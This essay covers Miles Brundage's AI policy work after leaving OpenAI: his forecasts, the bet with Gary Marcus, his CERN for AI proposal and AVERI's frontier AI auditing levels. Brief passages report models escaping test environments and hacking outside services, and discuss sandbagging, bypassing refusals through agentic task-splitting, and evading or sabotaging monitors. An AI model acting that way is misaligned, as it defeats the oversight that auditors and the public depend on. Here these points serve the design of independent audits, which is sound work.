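# Miles Brundage after OpenAI: independent AI policy work and the founding of AVERI

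## Why Brundage left OpenAI and what he planned to do

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked for six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in October 2024. He now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit think tank that he co-founded in 2025 and launched publicly in January 2026. AVERI aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal", as Brundage put it in *The Launch of AVERI*. In these audits, independent experts would check a company's claims about safety and security, with access to the company's unpublished information.

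Brundage came to AI from energy policy. After earning a degree in political science, he spent two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, then went to Arizona State University for a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. According to the biography on his website, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018, joined OpenAI in 2018, and completed the doctorate in 2019. At OpenAI he began as a research scientist on the policy team and became Head of Policy Research. His last post was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board.

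His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the problems they find. They also led work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI has run on it. His team also assessed how several generations of OpenAI's technology affected society, according to *Miles Brundage*, his profile at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where he is a fellow. Red teaming and system cards gave outsiders some view of the models, but OpenAI ran both programmes on its own terms. In an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Brundage said one lesson of the job was that companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

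### Frontier AI and AGI readiness

Brundage has used the term "frontier AI" throughout his writing since leaving OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), AVERI's founding paper, applies it to any general-purpose model or system that is a year or less behind the most capable ones across a wide range of benchmarks. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as the best systems improve. The paper defines the category by capability, rather than computing power or research spending, because capability is more directly related to the risks.

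AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Brundage thinks the term is overloaded and implies a yes-or-no threshold rather than a range of capability, and his team had been working on a scheme of levels to replace it. He used "AGI readiness" to mean readiness to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He considered separately whether OpenAI was fit to look after such systems and whether the world was able to manage them, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors.

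### The reasons he gave

Brundage announced his departure in an October 2024 post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He called his position "essentially my dream job" and gave three reasons for leaving, which he said were related and hard to rank.

Brundage left partly because he wanted more time and freedom to publish. He had no time for several research topics he thought important, and he believed work on some of them would have more effect if it came from outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its output so heavily scrutinised, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's position on reviewing staff publications. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but he said that for him "the constraints have become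 too much".

He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working in it every day, and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Part of his aim was to be believed when he warned that AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act sooner. He had noticed that listeners often dismissed such warnings as hype when they came from a company selling AI. Leaving meant knowing less about the newest systems, but he judged that the public evidence was enough to make the case for urgency.

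His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told OpenAI's executives and board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. He thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside the company.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Press coverage gave the line prominence, but the qualification that followed it changes its meaning a good deal. He distinguished between whether a company is ready now and whether it is on track to be ready when the time comes. Being on track, he wrote, would depend on how safety culture developed inside companies, how regulation changed their incentives, and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a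 step in the right direction.

The judgement is milder than it sounds, since a company can be preparing properly and still be unready for systems that nobody has built yet. But Brundage added that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career. The post does not list those gaps or give outsiders a way to tell whether a company is ready, so readers had to trust his assessment, just as the public had to trust OpenAI's.

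### What became of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage wrote in the same post that OpenAI was breaking up the team he led. The team's economic research group, until recently a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage was working with his colleague Joshua Achiam to hand some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Achiam was setting up.

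Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, described its break-up under oath in May 2026, when she testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell told the jury that the team had thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and had worried in particular about a few companies gaining control of too much AI capability. She learned at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded. OpenAI let its members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Without such work, she said, it would be "difficult to achieve the mission". Her testimony is one insider's view, and no court adopted it. Musk's lawyers had called her, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*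 records that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

In early 2026, OpenAI also dissolved Mission Alignment, which was to inherit some of the team's projects. It moved the group's seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam among several safety staff who had left. The work may have continued, because people can take a project to another team, but OpenAI had closed both groups within about a year and a half.

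### Two readings of the departure

By his own account, Brundage left OpenAI on good terms because he thought he could do more elsewhere. He wrote that working there was among the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and that in many or most cases they should take the chance. He especially recommended jobs in safety and security, but also jobs in research and product for people who would use their influence to push the company in a safer direction. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would "fully support" his decision to pursue policy research outside industry.

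Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, interpreted the resignation differently, grouping it with those of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and treating the end of the AGI Readiness team as a further sign that OpenAI was moving away from safety. Meyer also offered a more ordinary explanation, that Brundage's job had shrunk from covering safety testing methods and current governance questions to handling a possible superhuman AI, while OpenAI hired senior people from politics and government to run policy. Meyer speculated that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage had not answered a request for comment.

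*End of an Era*, an article in the online AI publication Obsolete, gives the fullest critical reading of Brundage's departure, which its writer took as another sign that OpenAI "as we knew it, is dead". The writer pointed first to the timing. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company as a condition of keeping the money, and Brundage had said in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what had drawn him there. The writer also pointed to how many people had already left. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had 29 authors then at OpenAI, of whom five remained, though the writer concedes that five years is a very long time at a start-up. Finally, the writer inferred from Brundage's third reason for leaving that the executives were perhaps not listening to him, since he would surely have new advice to give in future and yet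 had finished advising them.

Brundage's post supports the complaint about publishing, but not quite as the journalists reported it. Meyer reported him as saying that OpenAI's limits had grown more restrictive, and the Obsolete article said the company policed him too harshly. Brundage wrote only that the constraints had become too much for him, and he attributed part of the difficulty to OpenAI's fame. He wrote at length about companies cutting corners on safety, but added that the point was not specifically about OpenAI. He did not mention the restructuring. On the claim that executives would not listen, he said that he had told them about the gaps but not what they did next, which is consistent with the company either acting on his advice or ignoring it.

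His silence on such matters is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, however. Altman was among those who commented on drafts of the post. The Obsolete article also suggests that Brundage may have been tactful because public criticism might scare careful people away from OpenAI, which would make things worse if the culture there could still change. His farewell message to staff, which the article reproduces, lends this some support because it suggests that he was worried about the company. He told colleagues that "We only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes", warned them against groupthink, and said that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard.

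Most likely, Brundage meant the reasons he gave and also thought that OpenAI's safety culture needed work that he could no longer do best from inside the company. The post does not show that he believed OpenAI had abandoned its mission. He wrote his harsher criticism of the company after he left.

### Six interests and a plan for independence

Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit and combine research with advocacy. He wanted to do both because he thought some good ideas already existed and lacked only public awareness or political will. His examples were funding for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing AI, and for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is supposed to track advanced chips after they leave the country.

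He named six research interests: assessing and forecasting AI progress (which he had once advised others not to spend time on), regulating the safety and security of frontier AI, the economic effects of AI, speeding up its beneficial uses, compute governance (policy that works through control of computing hardware), and what he called "AI grand strategy", the overall question of how humanity should ensure that AI benefits everyone. The topics ranged from robot taxes to whether countries might share a veto over the largest uses of computing power. Brundage expected to narrow his focus to one or two topics after some months of exploring.

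The list included the problem that auditing is meant to solve, though it did not mention auditing by name. Under regulation, Brundage wrote that he was excited about how companies could "credibly demonstrate safety" while protecting valuable and potentially dangerous intellectual property. He compared this to arms control, where a state must show that it is keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets. He argued that if companies cannot check on each other, each assumes that its rivals are cutting corners and is tempted to do the same. A trustworthy way of checking would give them less reason to do so.

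OpenAI had offered to support Brundage's new venture with funding, API credits (free use of its models through its paid developer interface) and early access to new models, and had assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage said that he appreciated the offer but had not yet accepted any of it, because it might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. He planned to decide with his future colleagues, weighing that risk against the research the support would make possible. Refusing all of it would make it harder to stay close to the state of the art, as he wanted to, because the AI companies control access to it.

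He expected people to question his views as well as his funding. Some would think him too fond of the industry. Others would point to his many connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supplied money and people to AI safety. He had often criticised the movement and did not consider himself a member. He planned to work with people of differing views and to make such labels look unfair to anyone paying close attention. The question of company support stayed open for longer. When AVERI launched fifteen months later, OpenAI was one of five companies that had offered it API credits.

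## What he has argued as an independent writer

Brundage wrote a great deal in his first few months outside OpenAI, mostly on his Substack newsletter. He co-wrote a comment on European AI rules, drew up a plan for a single international AI project, called for comprehensive US regulation within about a year, and made a public bet on how fast AI would improve. Most of this rested on his belief that very capable AI was close and that hardly anyone had prepared for it.

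### Urgency and forecasting

A few years before he left OpenAI, Brundage told effective altruists that forecasting AI progress was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many sensible policies were much the same whatever its timing. By October 2024 he had changed his mind. He thought most policymakers act only when a problem looks urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is urgent. His example was COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

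On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". Companies had come this far by training ever larger neural networks, first to predict text and then to solve real tasks through trial and error. He thought they could go much further without a new paradigm, using more trial and error, bigger data centres, agents that operate a computer, and AI that does more of the research. In his view, only a war over AI or a catastrophe that led to a government crackdown would leave them short of ideas, chips or energy.

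Brundage admitted that he had no airtight argument. He insisted that company staff had no secret insight and that all the evidence was public, yet he asked readers who suspected the companies' chief executives of hype to "please, please trust me". He had left OpenAI partly so that people would believe him on this point, but he still relied on his standing as a former insider.

His goals for the end of 2025 included comprehensive AI regulation in the US, far more technical expertise in government and much better safety culture at companies. He had recently decided that security should come first, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, and a government can't govern the technology without controlling where weights go. He called for a large public-private partnership to build secure chips and data centres. The US still had no comprehensive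 federal AI law when 2025 ended.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has worked with Brundage, is much less sure of the dates. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball guesses that systems which might force a rethinking of government will first appear between 2029 and 2035, and would not be at all surprised if they came much later. Nobody knows what they will be like, and preparing for them is radically different from governing "really good LLMs", the language models people already use. This is a serious objection to demanding a comprehensive law within a year, since lawmakers would be guessing at what they were regulating. The objection matters less for security, where Brundage's old advice to effective altruists still holds, because stolen weights are a problem on either timetable.

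### The bet with Gary Marcus

Ten days after the o3 post, Brundage bet money on his forecast with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, which they drew from Marcus's earlier essays. They left out anything involving robots.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: write persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The last four are at the limit of human ability. AI would have to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into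 a form a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their share whatever happens, so in practice the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. At those odds, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he is about 91% sure of winning. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, allowing roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. The AI can be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

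Even if AI passes all six easier tasks, it must also pass two of the hardest four, so it has to succeed with at least one of the book, the screenplay or the discovery. In early 2025, 54 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to its page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. AI has improved a great deal since, so their estimate is a poor guide to his chances as of December 2026, when the bet had a year left to run. Much will depend on what the judges count as Pulitzer calibre.

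One reader objected under the post that prize-winning work would show far more than AGI. But Brundage had predicted AI that would be better than people at nearly everything, so a test at the top of human ability seems fair. The bet's date is stricter than his original forecast, because "the next few years" could run past 2027. He might lose the bet even if his forecast was only a little early.

### A "CERN for AI"

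Brundage's most ambitious proposal was that companies and countries should build the most advanced AI together. He raised the idea in a guest lecture at Berkeley, regretted not preparing more on it, and then worked it out at length in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He used the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose expensive instruments many countries built and manage jointly. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had produced a detailed plan.

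In his version, a small but growing coalition would start by designing chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could steal a model's weights. Its members would then pool their safety research, try to break each other's models, and agree on how much risk to accept before each advance. Next, they would combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would share the benefits through remote access and weaker versions of the models that others could run. He put security first because, without it, reckless people would probably steal whatever the coalition built.

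His moral argument was that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so no company or government should develop it for its own profit or advantage. His practical argument was that a company that pauses to fix a safety problem falls behind rivals of similar ability, while a joint project with a huge lead could take its time. A smaller rival would have little to gain from cutting corners on safety because it could not catch up. Members of the project could commit resources in turns so that none took a big risk. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%.

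Brundage acknowledged that he was unsure what to do about military uses and that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He also thought a badly designed project could concentrate power dangerously, so he wanted many governments and members of the public to have a say over it, perhaps with some decision-makers chosen by lot. He conceded that it might fail like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, but saw some hope in how few companies can make the equipment for advanced chips.

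*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls instead for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities that other people run. An AI version could check the work of companies and states that build their own systems, so rivals would not have to merge their most valuable work, but it would do less than a CERN to end the race between them. In the Berkeley post, Brundage had already written that he might start an organisation to develop the CERN idea and work on related problems. One was how sceptical outsiders could verify an AI system's safety without making it less secure, and AVERI took up the problem of verification.

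Other people use the name "CERN for AI" for different plans. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, presents the project as a remedy for Europe's weakness in technology, whereas Brundage wanted a worldwide project led at first by the US. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer to Brundage's view at Davos in January 2026. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. Hassabis answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. The interviewer's wording took the other companies' agreement for granted, though getting it is the hard part.

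### Competition with China

The joint project needed a long lead, which Brundage argued early in 2025 is hard to keep in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-source reasoning model that alarmed American investors and policymakers. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage described the model as the latest example of a pattern that began with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Whenever OpenAI reached a new level of performance, other companies matched it within a few years at most, and usually within months. They often spent much less because they could build on published research. Brundage argued that developers needed computing power, data and at most a few hundred talented people, and that the US had no secret ingredient to protect.

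He still wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them, which he thought was probably why DeepSeek had trouble serving millions of new users. But he thought China would gain great military and economic power from AI even in second place, and that only a ruinous war could stop it. So the US would have to compete with China while cooperating on, for example, measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping AI under human control and agreeing rules for military use. When he left OpenAI, he had called for a way to show other countries that Western AI did not threaten their safety or the stability of their regimes.

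Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew a more hawkish lesson from DeepSeek's releases. He wrote in an essay, reproduced as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, that they made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Both men wanted controls, but Amodei put more weight on staying ahead of China. They disagreed largely about how much a lead is worth. Brundage allowed that the US might build dramatically better models if AI engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. If that happened, even a short lead could matter enormously.

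Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Brundage complained about an op-ed that took DeepSeek as proof that controls don't matter. But he accepted part of the Brookings argument, because he thought the controls had made Chinese companies more concerned with efficiency and might help them dominate open-source AI. R1 can't settle whether the controls have slowed China down or sped it up, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

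The R1 argument also weakens the case for a "CERN for AI", because a joint project has little time to stop and solve a safety problem if rivals catch up within months. Brundage had partly anticipated this. He expected the project to draw on a wider pool of talent and to compartmentalize its discoveries so that a single leak would reveal less. But he conceded that outside competitors would limit how long it could slow down, and that China might rival the West in computing power within several years.

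### OpenAI's account of GPT-2

Brundage avoided directly criticizing OpenAI when he resigned. He was blunter in March 2025, when the company published a post about its approach to safety that touched on his past work. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse and then released it in stages. In the new post, the company attributed this caution to the belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap, which made it sensible to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now preferred "iterative deployment", or releasing systems and learning from how people use them.

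In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage praised most of OpenAI's post but said that it rewrote the history of GPT-2. He said the company had already practiced iterative deployment then, releasing the model step by step and sharing lessons as it went, and that its caution had not depended on expecting a sudden leap. He feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would "just keep shipping" unless someone with a safety concern had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

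OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its account has some support from 2019, when many academic researchers called its warnings about GPT-2 overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Brundage took part in the discussions about the release, so he is a good witness to what the staff believed, though he was also defending his own work. It is harder to say whether they were too cautious. GPT-2's weakness by today's standards does not show that it was foolish to check first. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shared Brundage's wider worry, telling Nolan that OpenAI gave the impression of preparing justifications for actions that might not meet its past safety standards.

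### What to regulate

Brundage is less keen on broad rules than his call for "comprehensive" US regulation suggests. A month before that call, he and Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, commented on the first draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies could choose to follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and Ball advised the drafters in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that "less is more" in defining systemic risks, the dangers that bring stricter duties.

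The draft covered large-scale discrimination and invited companies to consider harms as broad as damage to "society as a whole". Brundage and Ball thought this would spread companies' and regulators' attention too thin. They would keep five risks that developers can test for before release: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that carries out AI research by itself, and persuasion and manipulation. They thought the EU should add others only if developers could measure them in advance and the harm was extreme, such as the equivalent of more than $10 billion in damage.

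They were stricter about openness, arguing that a company should usually tell the public whatever it tells the businesses that build on its model, including the goals and values it has given the model. They also wanted companies to disclose their security standards, regulators to report how often they let companies redact information, and the law to protect employees who report safety problems to the authorities. They suggested updating the code about once a year.

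A narrow list is easier to enforce, but it leaves out harms the drafters had tried to cover, those that appear only after many people have used a system. Brundage and Ball also proposed judging each model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available. They objected that the draft was more lenient toward developers who copied an earlier company's model without copying its precautions, but their own test could have a similar effect, because a second model of equal ability would count as adding little risk. They acknowledged that someone would still have to define which models count as similar and available.

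### Whether to slow down

Brundage was confident that AI would progress rapidly, but he was unsure such a pace was ideal and thought there should be "brakes", as he and Marcus noted in the terms of their bet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help plan an AI slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Brundage responded with an op-ed in the Guardian in August. AInauten's summary of the op-ed, *I worked at OpenAI* (2026), links the workers' appeal to reports that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked outside services. Brundage argued that a company that bets on safety and longer cycles does not automatically lose the race, and sketched how companies could prepare for a slower phase.

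This view is more hopeful about individual companies than the one he held in 2024, when he thought intense competition left them little leeway. Ball had described the commercial problem in June, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Developers recover much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay costs them money. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to almost the whole world.

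Ball's argument is strongest against a delay that keeps a finished model off the market while rivals carry on. If every company slowed its research, each model would stay at the frontier longer and have more time to earn back its cost, although investors who had counted on fast growth might still lose money. Some people in the industry had begun to hope for something like this. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. But a company that slows down voluntarily needs a way to tell whether its rivals have done the same.

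## AVERI's case for auditing whole companies

AVERI wants outside auditors to do this kind of checking, and its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, sets out how. The paper has 48 authors from universities, testing organisations, think tanks and an insurance company. Apart from Brundage, the corresponding author, they do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### What an audit involves

In the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, outside experts verify a company's specific claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They also evaluate systems or organisations, for example by finding out how much a model can help with a cyberattack. They then compare their findings with relevant standards. If they only verified claims, a company could pass by making true but vague ones, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

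Both jobs depend on secure access to unpublished information, but most outside testers see only what an ordinary user sees. The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their model weights private. Open-weight models raise different problems, which the paper largely leaves aside.

Brundage had argued for something similar while he was at OpenAI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that AI companies had adopted ethical principles without giving outsiders a way to check compliance. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence can support or refute. They pointed out that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not because of the company's publicity about safety.

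Third-party auditing was one of ten recommendations in the 2020 paper, which called only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. The paper left open whether the auditors should be private experts, government agencies, an independent body with government backing, or even a company's own staff, provided the company published some of the results. The 2026 proposal concentrates on the safety and security of frontier AI, whereas the earlier paper also considered biased search engines and medical systems. It also no longer accepts a company's own staff as sufficient.

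### Why outsiders need to see confidential information

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more cannot settle a claim that rests on confidential facts. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them. It may also have good reason not to disclose how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even when the facts are safe to publish, interpreting them can take an expert.

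The company has the facts and the experts to assess itself, but it also has an interest in the result. Managers may press safety staff to approve a release on schedule, and people who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts. One of the paper's examples is Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management.

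Brundage thinks people should accept this argument whatever they believe about the dangers of AI. In his launch post, he wrote that even if AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, companies should not "check their own homework" on safety and security. People built whole industries to make electrical goods and online payments safe without believing that either threatened human survival. Brundage gave Kahn the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested to make sure it doesn't catch fire.

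The comparison makes a good case for outside testing, but not for everything AVERI wants. The laboratory tests the battery but does not interview the manufacturer's staff about safety culture or spend years watching how managers reach decisions. Financial auditing is a closer precedent, because accountants do examine a company's confidential records and internal controls. But the most intrusive audits make sense only if AI could do far more harm than a vacuum cleaner, so people who think it is a normal technology could reasonably support only the lower levels of auditing.

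### Transparency, government testing and internal review

Public transparency has clear advantages over auditing. Anyone can examine what a company publishes, including researchers who would never get an auditing contract, and the public doesn't have to trust a small group of auditors who depend on the company for access. In a 2024 Time article, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed four ways to make frontier developers more transparent. Brundage and colleagues cite the article and agree that companies should publish more. They also accept that research using only public access is easier to scale up. Auditors would examine what has to stay private and check that a company had redacted only what it needed to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already done this kind of check by reading the full version of a safety document and commenting publicly on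 the redactions. Ball evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches, since he also co-wrote the auditing paper and advises AVERI.

Government testing is a more plausible substitute for private audits. Public agencies don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can handle state secrets. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. They propose that private organisations carry out the audits while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

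Their own figures weaken the point about hiring. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, while they put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, another specialist tester, at 15 to 20. Their worry about power is more convincing. A government that both regulates and inspects AI companies could use an inspection to punish one it disliked.

Internal review is the easiest to arrange, and internal reviewers can know the systems far better than outsiders. The 2020 paper praised work by Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues on how companies could audit themselves. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, sorted hundreds of ways of assessing AI, from internal reviews to adversarial outside audits, and concluded that each trades access for credibility. AVERI is trying to avoid that trade by giving outsiders nearly the access insiders have. Brundage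 and colleagues want companies to keep their internal checks but do not think employees can be independent enough to reassure a sceptical public.

### Why the company is the unit

An auditor could assess a single model thoroughly and correctly and still give people the wrong idea of how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

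- **Portfolio blindness** means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not.
- **Configuration drift** means that the system changes after the audit. The model may be the same, but the company has since connected it to a new tool or relaxed a filter.
- **Safe parts can make an unsafe assembly.** A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help with the same task when it runs inside an agent that breaks the work into many small steps.
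- **Security boundaries may not match.** A company may guard its public service carefully and store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

Under the paper's proposal, auditors would therefore examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records could reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned. Interviews might show that staff ignore a well-written release policy.

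These audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- unintended system behaviour, which includes an AI deleting important files or escaping human control
- information security, including the theft of weights or users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or AI that encourages self-harm

The social category is a change from Brundage's advice to the EU, since emotional dependence is hard to test for before release. The list leaves out broader changes, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills they no longer practise, because these are hard to trace to any one company. Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found that they covered every case of serious harm involving frontier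 AI. This is some reassurance about present risks, but past incidents can't show whether the list will cover the new dangers that AVERI most wants to prevent.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditing a whole company in depth would take years, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, since a very thorough audit could find that the company's safeguards are terrible.

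Auditors get more access with each level. With black-box access, they can ask a system questions and see its answers. With gray-box access they can also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they can see everything. The costs and readiness dates in the table are estimates Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
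|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box access to versions of one system, with some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | About $300,000 to $600,000 | Available now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
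| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; power to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

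The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, it suggests that a company could count as "leading" if it had built a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art.

The minimum, AAL-1, fits poorly with the rest of the argument because an audit at that level looks mainly at one system and gives the public little information about the company as a whole. It is therefore open to most of the abstraction errors the paper warns against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this. They ultimately want audits of whole companies, but they defend AAL-1 as better than letting a company assess itself. That is reasonable, provided nobody mistakes an AAL-1 audit for an audit of the whole company.

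### Following one claim up the levels

Suppose a company claims that none of its AI systems can reliably help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack.

At AAL-1, auditors spend three weeks testing one of the systems, with some of its safety filters switched off, and find no evidence that it can. The company probably hasn't missed anything obvious in that system. But a more skilled tester might have got the system to do more, or the model might have been "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors also take the company's word that its customers use the same model.

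An AAL-2 audit addresses much of this. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, use information from inside the model to look for sandbagging, and compare the tested model's statistical signature with that of the model customers use. They also read the records of the decision to release the model and ask staff what happened. This makes it much less likely that the company's claim rests on careless testing or cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that the systems they examined are representative of the rest.

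With AAL-3 access, auditors no longer have to assume this. They can examine every model, and they account for the company's computing power so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. They also continue monitoring as the systems change. A much more capable hacking model elsewhere in the company would be hard to hide unless someone had tampered with the records or the monitoring equipment.

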